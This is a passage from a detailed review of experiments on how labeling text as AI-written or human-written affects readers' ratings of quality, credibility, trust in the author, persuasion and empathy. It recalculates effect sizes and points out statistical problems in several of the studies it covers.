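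Participants rated the story from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it. Todasco and Cesare excluded 46 people who failed a check on the label or the plot, which left 254.

| Label | Participants | Average of the four ratings | Standard deviation | Estimated writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 77 | 4.72 | 1.28 | 148 minutes |
| AI | 83 | 4.52 | 1.54 | 6 minutes |
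| None | 94 | 4.37 | 1.40 | 75 minutes |

The differences between the ratings could be due to chance, both for the combined score and for each of the four questions. Unlabeled stories scored lowest, although Todasco and Cesare had predicted that these stories would score between the other two groups.

The AI label cut participants' average estimate of writing time from 148 minutes to 6, so inattention to the label can't explain the lack of a penalty. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few answers of many hours from dominating the result. Participants who thought a story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more, which Todasco and Cesare attribute to the effort heuristic, the tendency to infer quality from effort.

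Averages can also hide differences between readers. Participants with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written, but those with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference. For each standard deviation increase in attitude toward AI, willingness to recommend was 1.17 points higher for AI-labeled stories and 0.39 points higher for human-labeled ones.

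### Whether the two results conflict

One set of experiments found a significant penalty and the other did not, but they do not necessarily conflict, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. It is more useful to compare the range of penalties consistent with each result.

The gap between the human and AI labels in Todasco and Cesare's experiment was 4.72 − 4.52 = 0.20 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the two groups combined gives Cohen's d:

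combined standard deviation = √[(76 × 1.28² + 82 × 1.54²) / 158] ≈ 1.42

d = 0.20 / 1.42 ≈ 0.14

The uncertainty in d depends mostly on the size of the groups:

standard error ≈ √(1/77 + 1/83) ≈ 0.158

95% interval = 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.158, or about −0.17 to 0.45

A positive d means that texts scored higher with the human label. The interval includes both zero and the 0.24 from the 16 experiments. Both estimates are positive. They differ by 0.10, which is less than one standard error, so the data give no reason to think that the underlying effects differ.

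The next calculation shows how large the experiment would have had to be. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a d of 0.2, this gives 15.7 / 0.04, or about 390 people per group. For the 0.24 in the larger project it gives about 270. Todasco and Cesare had 77 and 83, so even if the true penalty was 0.24, they had only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. They acknowledge that their experiment could detect medium effects but not small ones.

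Their result is evidence against a large penalty. A d above 0.45, or about 0.64 points on the seven-point scale, would be hard to reconcile with the data. But the result is compatible with a penalty of the size Raj and colleagues found, no penalty, or a slight preference for the AI label. The interval is also too wide to show whether the penalty faded between 2024 and 2025.

Even the upper limit of 0.45 applies only to these two stories, and most of the gap came from *Firefly Summer*, which scored 4.84 under the human label and 4.42 under the AI label. *The Endless Summer* scored 4.63 and 4.60. The label check also excluded the most participants from the group that read *Firefly Summer* under the human label, where 27% failed to recall the author, compared with 12% in the other groups. These exclusions may have shifted the gap.

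The comparison with unlabeled stories is a little more informative about a penalty for AI alone. Stories with the AI label scored 0.15 points higher than stories with no label, and the same calculation gives a 95% interval from a penalty of 0.19 standard deviations to an advantage of 0.40. The AI label therefore probably did not lower ratings by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the unlabeled stories had no author line at all, so part of the difference may come from naming any author.

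## Ratings of answers, summaries and essays

When people compare chatbots, they mostly rate practical writing, such as answers to questions, summaries of articles, and arguments for or against something. Labels change ratings of these texts too, but by very different amounts. When raters knew the true sources, the share of choices going to AI texts fell by about 16 percentage points in one experiment and by less than 4 in another.

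### Rewritten paragraphs, summaries and arguments

The larger figure comes from a paragraph experiment, one of three that Zhu and colleagues ran in the same way. For each task, they took 200 human texts and had the same three models each write a counterpart to every text, which gave 600 pairs. Three workers judged each pair under each labeling condition, for 16,200 judgments across the three tasks.

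In the summary task, workers saw a full news article and picked the better of two short summaries. In the persuasion task, they read two arguments of about 240 words on a controversial topic, such as whether social media sites should verify their users' identities, and picked the one that made the better case. The table shows how often they chose the human-written text.

| Task | Blind | Open-label | Swapped-label | Gap (open minus swapped) |
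|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten paragraph | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| News summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive text | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 2 points, so workers had no clear preference about paragraphs or arguments when the texts were unlabeled. They did prefer the AI summaries, by 55% to 45%, but when the summaries were correctly labeled, the AI ones trailed by 22 points.

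The label had about the same effect whichever model had written the text. Across the three tasks and three models, the gap between the open-label and swapped-label conditions ranged from 30 to 38 points. Llama 3.1 8B was by far the smallest of the three models, but workers in the blind condition chose its summaries over the human ones slightly more often than they chose GPT-4o's.

The paper's abstract puts the preference for the human label at "over 30%", which is a relative increase. A rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is 16 percentage points, or about a third of the starting value. The text gives the relative increase for persuasive writing as 26.1%, but the percentages in the paper's table imply about 30%.

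A statistical test showed that workers' guesses about authorship were related to their preferences, so the guesses may have influenced the blind results. Workers guessed right about 57% of the time for summaries, so some may have marked down a summary because they suspected a machine had written it. As in the style experiment, such guesses would not affect the gap between the two labeled conditions.

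The workers' low pay and speed may have enlarged the effect. They earned 42 to 60 cents per task, and half of them finished the summary task, which included a full article, in about four minutes or less. Someone who skims two similar texts has little besides the labels to judge them by. Haverals and Martin's later experiment with Prolific participants found an effect in the same direction but less than half as large, although on a different task.

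### Answers to everyday questions

Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, compared human and AI answers to 25 questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, ranging from "What started WWII?" to how to undo a change in the programming tool Git. Each question had a human answer and answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Each of the 846 participants saw five questions, with the human answer beside one of the AI answers, and chose between them. The survey showed the sources to 401 participants and hid them from the other 445.

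People who didn't know the sources chose the human answer 588 times out of 2,006 (29.3%), compared with 583 times out of 1,773 (32.9%) among people who did. Disclosure therefore reduced the AI answers' share by 3.6 percentage points, but people who knew the sources still chose them about two-thirds of the time.

Parshakov and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic regression, which models the log odds of choosing the human answer and adjusts for characteristics such as age, gender and education. Knowing the source had a coefficient of 0.109. Raising *e* to that power turns it into an odds ratio:

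odds ratio = e^0.109 ≈ 1.12

Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%, which would lift a 29.3% share to about 31.6%. The odds ratio from the raw counts is slightly larger, at 1.18, possibly in part because the regression covers only 3,206 of the 3,779 choices. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the odds ratio was 1.8 to 1.9.

The statistics behind the 0.109 are weak. Each person made several choices, so researchers normally group (or "cluster") the data by participant when they calculate the margin of error. Parshakov and colleagues clustered by gender instead. That leaves at most three groups (women, men and people who did not state a gender), and the method needs dozens to work well. The resulting standard error of 0.051 is smaller than it would be even if every choice had come from a different person:

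standard error ≈ 1 / √(3,206 × 0.31 × 0.69 × 0.25) ≈ 0.076

Here 0.31 and 0.69 are the overall shares of human and AI choices, and 0.25 reflects the nearly even split between people who knew the source and people who didn't. With this larger standard error, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.96 to 1.30, which includes 1, or no effect. Repeated answers from the same people would normally widen the interval further. The raw counts give stronger evidence of a shift, since the 3.6-point difference is 2.4 standard errors from zero, but that calculation also treats every choice as independent. There was most likely a small shift toward human answers, but its size is uncertain.

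The paper's text and tables also disagree in places:

- The researchers started with 993 people and excluded 130, which leaves 863, not 846.
- The text claims that people turned against human answers to humanities and life-science questions once they knew the source. The regression table implies only a weaker shift toward them. The coefficient is 0.206 for health questions, and subtracting the adjustments of 0.111 and 0.130 for the other two fields leaves 0.095 and 0.076, both still positive.
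- The regression also suggests that women prefer human answers, with a coefficient of 0.047 and a standard error of 0.015. The standard error is about a fifth of what independent choices would give, so this result probably comes from clustering by gender.

*Evaluating User Bias in Content Preference* (Matkin, 2024), the study's public registration, was filed before the study began and describes a design in which no participant would learn the sources. It does not mention comparing informed and uninformed people, though parts of it remain private. The team may have chosen such comparisons after seeing the data, which makes the resulting findings, such as those about programmers, harder to trust. HSE University's summary of the study, *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, nevertheless describes the bias as especially strong among people with technical backgrounds.

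Length may explain part of the AI answers' lead. Human answers averaged 265 words, and the four models' averages ranged from 283 to 351. Length can't explain the effect of disclosure, because both groups rated answers from the same set.

### Essays with more or less help from AI

Li and colleagues studied writing produced by people and AI together in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024). They first had 407 Prolific workers write 200 to 250 words each, either a short story or an essay about a statement such as "Nowadays it is easier to maintain good health than it was in the past". Some wrote alone, and others wrote a draft that ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5-turbo, could only edit and polish. The rest had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions.

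The researchers then recruited 786 other people to each rate six pieces from 1 to 5 stars. Of these raters, 406 knew what ChatGPT had contributed and 380 did not. The table shows how knowing this changed the average rating.

| ChatGPT's contribution | Essays | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | No significant change | No significant change |
| Edited the writer's draft | No significant change | Lower (p = 0.011) |
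| Wrote the first draft | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower (p < 0.001) |

Raters seem to have cared about who produced the content. A program that polishes an essay's sentences leaves the argument to the writer, but many people may consider a story's wording part of its content. Li and colleagues suggest that raters gave less credit when the writer had made less effort, or expected more from a text once they knew AI had helped with it. The study did not test either explanation.

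Raters who knew about ChatGPT's role saw six pieces from the same category, while the others saw a mixture, which makes these results harder to interpret. A ChatGPT draft may look better beside unaided amateur writing than beside five other ChatGPT drafts, so its rating could be lower in the informed group even if the label had no effect. The same contrast should have raised the informed group's ratings of unaided writing, but those ratings hardly changed.

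*Label Over Logic?* later supported the distinction between editing and generating. In that 2026 experiment, 505 people rated the logic of online comments. Faulty comments scored 3.37 out of 5 when labelled "human with AI assistance" and 2.59 when labelled "AI with human assistance". Participants took the first label to mean human ideas polished by AI and the second to mean AI ideas refined by a person. Raj and colleagues' story readers made less of a distinction, marking stories down about as much when a person had used AI as when AI wrote alone.

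**Disagreement among raters.** Knowing about ChatGPT's role also made people disagree more about the same piece. The variance of the ratings rose significantly for essays that ChatGPT had drafted (p = 0.004) and for stories that it had edited (p = 0.005). This is what we would expect if only some raters react to a label. Suppose half of them take off 0.6 stars and the other half take off nothing. The average falls by 0.3 stars, and the variance rises by

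0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.09

The average penalty therefore depends on who is rating. Li and colleagues report that people who were confident in their own writing took 0.32 stars off ChatGPT-drafted essays, while less confident people took off 0.23. The 95% intervals overlap substantially (0.16 to 0.48 and 0.02 to 0.44), so the difference may be noise. People who knew ChatGPT less well reacted more strongly to its drafts, but those who knew it well accounted for most of the fall in ratings for stories it had edited.

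**Effects on the top of the ranking.** Li and colleagues also ranked the pieces on each topic by average rating. Disclosing ChatGPT's role significantly reduced the share of ChatGPT drafts among the top 10% and top 20% of essays, but made little difference to the ranking of stories. Their explanation is that ChatGPT's essays had more room to drop because they were rated especially well when its role was hidden, while its best stories had not stood out as much.

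In *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, Rae (2024) showed people human-written news, travel, health and humor texts and credited them to a person, a person with AI assistance, or AI. Participants were less satisfied when they thought AI was involved, but their judgments of the content did not change.

### Favoring humans or penalizing AI

A comparison with unlabeled text can separate a bonus for human authors from a penalty for AI. If H, A and U are the average ratings with a human label, an AI label and no label, then

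H − A = (H − U) + (U − A)

The difference H − U measures how much raters favor humans, and U − A measures how much they penalize AI. Either can be zero while their sum, H − A, stays the same.

Zhang and Gosline concluded in 2023 that favoring humans accounts for the effect, at least for advertising. In their experiment, as Parshakov and colleagues describe it, ten professionals from a large consulting firm and ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote advertisements for five products and messages for five campaigns, such as one to promote recycling. A professional alone wrote some of the texts, and GPT-4 alone wrote others. For the rest, either the professional or GPT-4 wrote the final version after seeing the other's draft.

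The researchers divided 1,203 online participants into three groups. The first group was not told who wrote the texts. The second knew that experts, GPT-4 or both had written them, but not how each one was produced. The third knew how each text was produced. Participants rated their satisfaction with each text from 1 to 7 and stated how much they would pay to use it.

When participants did not know how the texts had been produced, they were more satisfied with those that GPT-4 had written or finalized. Knowing that an expert alone had written a text raised their satisfaction with it by 0.09 points and the amount they would pay by about 20%. Knowing that GPT-4 had written or helped with a text made no significant difference. The experts' gains narrowed the gap, but GPT-4's texts still scored as well as theirs or better.

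This evidence is fairly weak because a change of 0.09 on a seven-point scale is tiny and the margins of error seem unreliable. The coefficients and test statistics imply a standard error of 0.030 for that change, but only 0.004 for another satisfaction comparison of about the same size, between the group that knew nothing and the group with partial information.

The label may also have carried prestige, because it credited the text to an expert from one of the world's best consulting firms. Zhang and Gosline reject this explanation because the group with partial information, who had read the same description, did not rate the experts' texts higher. But those participants could not tell which texts the experts had written, so they had no particular text to credit.

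Two experiments from 2026 found the same pattern. In *Label Over Logic?*, people rated the logic of faulty comments at 3.35 under a human label, 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Putting these into the formula gives

3.35 − 2.53 = (3.35 − 2.40) + (2.40 − 2.53)

0.82 = 0.95 − 0.13

The human label accounts for the whole difference, with no AI penalty. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. People also worked faster through comments labeled as written by a human or by a human with AI assistance, which suggests that these labels made them less watchful.

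Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine learning expertise to rate abstracts of research papers. The abstracts were either originals, originals edited by Llama 3.1 8B, or new ones that Llama wrote from the full paper. Part of the group knew which was which, and the rest had to guess. Ratings ran from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Trust, source hidden | Trust, source shown | Clarity, source hidden | Clarity, source shown |
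|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, edited by Llama | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Written by Llama | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Disclosure raised every rating, but trust in the AI-written abstracts rose by only 0.03. The exact differences deserve little weight because the sample is small and Akpinar and colleagues tested whether each rating differed from zero, not whether disclosure changed it.

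### What unlabeled readers already believe

Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their raters gave texts lower scores when they learned that ChatGPT had drafted them, but did not rate unaided writing any higher when they learned it was written without AI. What people assume about unlabeled texts could explain most of the conflict.

Li and colleagues introduced every piece as the work of a crowd worker, so uninformed raters probably assumed that a person had written it. A human label would then add nothing, and only learning of AI involvement could change their ratings. Participants in a 2026 experiment may instead suspect AI by default, so an AI label would confirm their suspicion and a human label would be new information. The same dislike of AI text could therefore lower ratings of AI-labeled text when raters assume a human author, and raise ratings of human-labeled text when they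 assume AI.

The guesses in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment fit part of this account. Readers who didn't know the source suspected some AI involvement in 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts they judged, so a human label could have removed suspicion in many cases. But they also thought a person had written or drafted 30 of the 33 abstracts that Llama had produced on its own. The true label should therefore have surprised the readers who saw it, yet they trusted those abstracts no less. The readers in this experiment don't seem to have penalized AI writing in general, but all of them had used LLMs, so other people may respond differently.

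If labels only raise ratings of human-written text, labeling a chatbot's answers "AI" would put them at a disadvantage only when a human answer appeared beside them. The same answers would be rated lower even on their own if labels lower ratings of AI text.

### How much of the AI text's lead survives

The table shows the AI text's lead over the human text in Elo points, so that the pairwise experiments can be compared. A negative number means the human text was ahead. The style figures come from Haverals and Martin.

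| Experiment | Blind | Open-label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 8 | −106 | −114 |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 35 | −76 | −111 |
| Persuasive texts (Zhu and colleagues) | 8 | −98 | −105 |
| Matching a literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 37 | −15 | −52 |
| Answers to questions (Parshakov and colleagues) | 153 | 124 | −29 |

In all five cases, the AI text at least matched the human text when raters didn't know the source, and did worse when they did. Whether it kept its lead depended on the size of that lead as well as on how much the labels changed ratings. The answers from GPT-4o and competing models started so far ahead that they would still have led after losing 114 points, as the rewritten paragraphs did. The AI summaries started 35 points ahead, so even GPT-4's smaller loss of 52 points in the style experiment would have put them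 behind.

Experiments using rating scales show a similar pattern, though the AI text usually kept its lead. GPT-4's advertisements were still rated about as highly as the experts' after disclosure. In Li and colleagues' study, pieces that ChatGPT drafted for writers scored higher than unaided writing when raters didn't know the source, and may still have scored higher when they did. However, the writers chose whether to use ChatGPT, so differences between them could explain some of that advantage.

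## Trust: believing the text, trusting the author, changing one's mind

Researchers use "trust" for at least three outcomes: how far readers believe the text (credibility), their opinion of the person, company or machine behind it (trust in the author), and whether reading it changes their own views (persuasion). An "AI" label can lower one of these without changing the others, so a claim that disclosure "reduces trust" means little unless we know which one the researchers measured.

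### Medical advice under three labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that measured credibility, with 2,280 people. ChatGPT 3.5 answered four questions that patients might ask online, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. A physician checked the answers, reworded them and added information. Everyone read the same exchanges, but the label credited the answers to a physician, to AI, or to a physician and AI together.

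In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the answers from 1 to 7. Those who saw the AI label rated the advice as less reliable (d = 0.28, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.43) and less empathetic (d = 0.27, interval 0.12 to 0.42) than those who saw the physician label. They found it just as easy to understand, so the AI label didn't lower every rating.

The pattern was the same in the second experiment, whose 1,230 participants matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Reis and colleagues also asked them how willing they would be to follow the advice. Participants were less willing under the AI label than under the physician label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

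Readers rated advice credited to both AI and a physician about as low as advice credited to AI alone. The joint label was the only accurate one of the three, since a physician had revised ChatGPT's answers, but the advice scored best under a false label. In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also report an "AI penalty" for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages.

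Neither medical experiment had an unlabeled group, so the gap may come partly from doctors' prestige as well as from doubts about AI. In the second experiment, Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people who misremembered the label, which can bias a comparison. But they excluded no one for this reason in the first experiment, and its results were much the same.

Later work only partly confirms that an AI label lowers credibility. Respondents in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* judged a policy article less accurate when it had an AI label. Other experiments found that the label did not change credibility, or increased it.

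### True and false claims

Many proposals for AI labels rest on the hope that labels will make mainly false claims less credible. Researchers tested this with 433 Chinese readers between March and May 2024. They had GPT-4 write eight short science posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumors that a fact-checking site had debunked. The survey software randomly chose whether each post carried a red warning that it was AI-generated. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

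The warning lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of the false ones. The coefficients imply a rise of about 0.71 points for the false posts:

0.922 − 0.209 ≈ 0.71

The warning narrowed the gap between ratings of true and false posts by 0.922, and 0.209 of that came from lower ratings of the true posts. The warning therefore made readers worse at telling the two apart. People with a more negative attitude toward AI lowered their ratings of the true posts more.

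The researchers suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as lacking the expertise and warmth that a good scientific explanation needs. The ratings could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the warning made readers less sure of their own judgment. In a pretest, the accurate posts had scored above 3.5 and the false ones between 1.5 and 2.5, so the warning moved both groups toward the middle of the scale.

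The increase for false posts is surprising, and it is based on only four such posts. In *Label Over Logic?*, the AI label barely raised the scores of faulty comments. The drop for accurate posts agrees better with other research.

### When disclosure raises credibility

By contrast, the machine learning experts who rated research abstracts for Akpinar and colleagues trusted most abstracts more when they knew the source. In their written comments, those who didn't know the source looked for signs of it, such as odd phrasing or needless jargon. One thought a human-written abstract might have been written by a non-native speaker or perhaps an LLM. Those who knew the source wrote more about substance, such as whether the abstract supported its conclusions with numbers. Disclosure may have increased trust because readers no longer had to guess the source and could focus on the research.

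The experiment itself may have raised that question. Readers in the hidden-source group had to estimate how likely it was that an LLM had been involved and then guess who wrote the abstract, so unlike ordinary blind readers, they had been asked to look for AI. A third group that only read and rated the abstracts would show whether suspicion distracts experts when nobody prompts them.

The readers also suspected LLM involvement less strongly than the paper suggests. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated its likelihood at 1.30 to 1.79 on average, depending on the type of abstract. Akpinar and colleagues describe these averages as above the midpoint, but the midpoint is 2. Readers who guessed that an LLM had written an abstract did not trust it less than those who guessed a person had, although only 10 of the 98 guesses were "LLM-generated".

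These readers may also have seen disclosure as a sign of honesty. About 39% of them belonged to a group that liked using LLMs but felt strongly that researchers should disclose it. The result may hold in fields where disclosure is a professional norm, but it is weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

### Trust in the person or organization

Readers can believe a text and still think less of whoever produced it, as happened among Rae's 1,641 participants. Each participant read three similar texts with different credits. The credits on the travel descriptions, for example, were "By Casey Scott", "By Corey Brown with AI assistance", and "AI-generated location description".

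| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Person | Person with AI assistance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How qualified the creator was | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| Satisfaction with the text | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| Effort put into the text | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.12 |

The differences in qualifications and satisfaction were statistically significant, and the overall effect on effort narrowly missed significance. All three were small, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The label had no significant effect on how trustworthy readers found the text. Rae asked the 1,207 people who read news, travel or health texts about this, so the study would very probably have detected a drop as large as the one for medical advice. An unknown name may carry less authority than a doctor's title, so readers' trust would have less room to fall when the credit changes to AI.

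Rae also asked participants to choose among the three texts, for example by picking the article they would share. The credits did not significantly affect these choices, and almost nobody mentioned them when explaining a choice. People cited their own interests and experience instead. One chose an article about anxiety because they suffered from it.

Schilke and Reimann studied trust in people and organizations more directly in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). The article reports 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants by Dibia's count. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results:

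- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed AI use.

These drops measure something different from Rae's ratings. A student who learns about the grading is judging the professor's conduct rather than a new text, and may feel that the professor owes it to students to read their essays. The percentages also can't be converted into Cohen's d without the spread of the ratings. The drops are good evidence that people think less of someone who admits to using AI, but they don't show that readers would believe that person's writing any less.

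Reimann told the University of Arizona that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. The drop was smaller among people with a favorable view of AI, according to Akpinar and colleagues' summary of the article. In the university's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, the researchers say their findings suggest that people lose even more trust if their AI use is exposed later than if they disclose it. They don't know whether disclosure will keep reducing trust as AI becomes more common.

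*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) describes a later experiment in which participants read short accounts of a situation. Disclosing AI use again lowered trust, and a replication found the same pattern. The paper attributes the drop to doubts about whether using AI is proper in that role.

How much an organization discloses may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed disclosure, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in trust after the one-line version. Readers checked sources more often with either disclosure, so a disclosure can change what readers do even when their trust scores stay the same.

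### Persuasion

Lawmakers who want labels on AI text often worry more about its influence than its ratings. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI content, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have imposed similar rules. Neither bill passed.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how much a message changed people's opinions. In July 2024, they asked 1,601 Americans to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a policy statement, for example that colleges should pay salaries to their athletes or that geoengineering is too risky to consider. Each person then read a message of about 100 words in favor of the statement and rated their agreement again.

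GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. The researchers then told some participants that the message came from "an expert AI model", told others that it came from a policy expert, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

| Label | Average change in agreement | Accuracy rating (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy expert | +10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
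| Expert AI model | +9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| None | +9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

On average, the messages moved people 9.74 points toward the position they argued for. Adjusted for topic and people's starting views, the change was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the human label (95% interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). It was 0.11 points larger under the AI label than with no label (from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger). Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share did not differ significantly either.

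Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label more relevant for policy, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabeled. The interval includes losses of up to 1.73 points, less than a fifth of the messages' effect. But only 39% of people who saw no label thought a person had written the message, while 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Because so many already suspected AI, this comparison may understate how much people's beliefs about the author matter.

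Disbelief in the labels is unlikely to explain the result. The paper reports that 94.6% of those who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed it. These figures are probably too high, because the test also counted people as believing the label if they had not questioned the authorship before the researchers asked about it.

When the researchers removed the 86 people who failed the test, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance (p = 0.063). The paper reports 29 exclusions for the AI label and 74 for the human label and calls them comparable, but these add up to 103, not 86. Exclusions of 29 and 57 would match both the total and the reported percentages. Even then, the human-label group lost about twice as many people, and those who remained may have been more inclined to accept a claim of human expertise.

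Older participants moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human label. The other four characteristics the researchers examined (political party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI) made no difference to how participants reacted to the label.

The researchers chose topics on which few people hold firm views. This makes any effect easier to detect, but the results may not apply to debates over abortion or immigration. Both labels also described the author as an expert, which an ordinary AI label would not do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 2026 chatbot experiment also found no effect on persuasion, but this is weak confirmation because nearly all the participants knew they were talking to AI.

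### Why a rating can fall while influence does not

The table gives the human label's advantage over the AI label on a common scale, in standard deviations (d). For Gallegos and colleagues, the standard deviation is calculated from the reported standard errors and a group size of about 534. For the change in agreement, it is about 0.74 × √534 ≈ 17.1 points, so d ≈ 1.04 / 17.1 ≈ 0.06.

| What the researchers measured | Experiment | Lead of the human label (d) |
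|---|---|---|
| Reliability of medical advice | Reis and colleagues | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) |
| Willingness to follow medical advice | Reis and colleagues | at least 0.31 |
| Qualifications of the creator | Rae | about 0.1 |
| Accuracy of a policy message | Gallegos and colleagues | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.19) |
| Change in agreement with the policy | Gallegos and colleagues | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |

No experiment in the table found lower ratings but unchanged persuasion. In the policy experiment, neither ratings nor persuasion changed much. The best evidence for a difference between the two within one experiment is *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, which found lower perceived accuracy but, according to its full title, "limited broader effects".

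A split would still make sense, because the two kinds of question have different subjects. Someone who rates a message is judging the message or its author, and the label bears directly on that judgment. Someone who says whether colleges should pay athletes is judging a policy, and the author is only one reason among several to change their mind. In a simple model,

change in opinion = effect of the argument + effect of the author's standing

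The label mainly affects trust in the author. Suppose a message moves readers by 10 points, of which 8 come from its argument and 2 from its author. If a label cuts trust in the author by 20%, as disclosure did for the graphic designers, the message's effect falls by only 0.4 points. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points, so they would almost certainly have missed a drop that small.

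The messages probably persuaded readers mainly through their arguments. Gallegos and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to include two expert sources and a quotation from an expert, so readers who distrusted the AI model could still believe a cited body such as the Food and Drug Administration. They also suggest that logical, evidence-based writing persuades people whoever wrote it, and that an AI label might do more harm to messages built on personal stories.

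Under this model, the effect should be larger when readers can't judge the argument and must rely on the author. For example, a patient who can't tell whether a treatment is right has to judge whether the person recommending it is competent. Reis and colleagues found that participants were indeed less willing to follow medical advice when the label mentioned AI, but they had asked participants to imagine themselves in a hypothetical patient's place.

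Their only measure of behavior did not show the effect seen in the ratings. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Under the physician label 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% under the AI label, a difference well within the margin of error of about 5 points. Saving a link shows curiosity about a service rather than a decision to act on its advice, so this result doesn't contradict the drop in willingness to follow the advice.

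A lower rating under an AI label is therefore poor evidence that the text will influence people less. If politicians require labels on AI-written propaganda, readers may like it less but still be persuaded by it. Earlier research cited by Gallegos and colleagues also found that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably track how persuasive the messages are. To measure influence, researchers need to record opinions before and after reading, or observe whether people share a text, check its sources or follow its advice.

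Average ratings can also hide distrust. In Dibia's analysis of Amazon reviews, the book that drew the most accusations of AI authorship had 4.1 stars out of 5, although half of its critical reviews alleged that AI had written it.

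## Empathy and feeling heard

Ratings of empathy are harder to interpret than ratings of quality because "empathetic" can mean two things. Someone who calls a reply empathetic may mean that its words suit the situation, for example by naming the right emotion and not rushing into advice, or that the writer understood and cared. A label saying who or what wrote the reply can change what a reader should conclude about the writer, even though the words stay the same.

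*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) divides empathy into sharing another person's feelings, working out what that person thinks and feels, and wanting to relieve their distress. The paper argues that AI has no feelings to share and no wish to help, so it can only write as if it did. Experiments can partly show whether this matters to the person who receives the reply.

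### Replies to people's own problems

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people on Prolific to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Some participants then received a reply from another participant, and others received one from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers kept the replies similar in length and told each recipient that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat, independently of who had actually written it.

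Recipients rated from 1 to 7 how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The "feeling heard" score is the average of these six ratings. Recipients also rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, how well the responder understood them, and how connected they felt to the responder. The table shows results for 455 people, taken from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Practice in experiments and statistical analysis"), Korean course notes which reanalyze the team's published data.

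| Rating | AI label minus human label | AI reply minus human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | −0.68 | +0.57 |
| Accuracy of the reply | −0.32 | +0.69 |
| Responder understood me | −0.70 | +0.72 |
| Connection to the responder | −0.93 | +0.64 |

Bing Chat wrote the better replies by every measure, and the AI label lowered every rating. For feeling heard, the label effect has a Cohen's d of 0.49, about twice as large as the penalty in Raj and colleagues' fiction experiments. The two effects were independent, since the AI label cost human replies as much as it cost Bing Chat's. We can therefore add them to estimate what would happen with true labels:

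0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11

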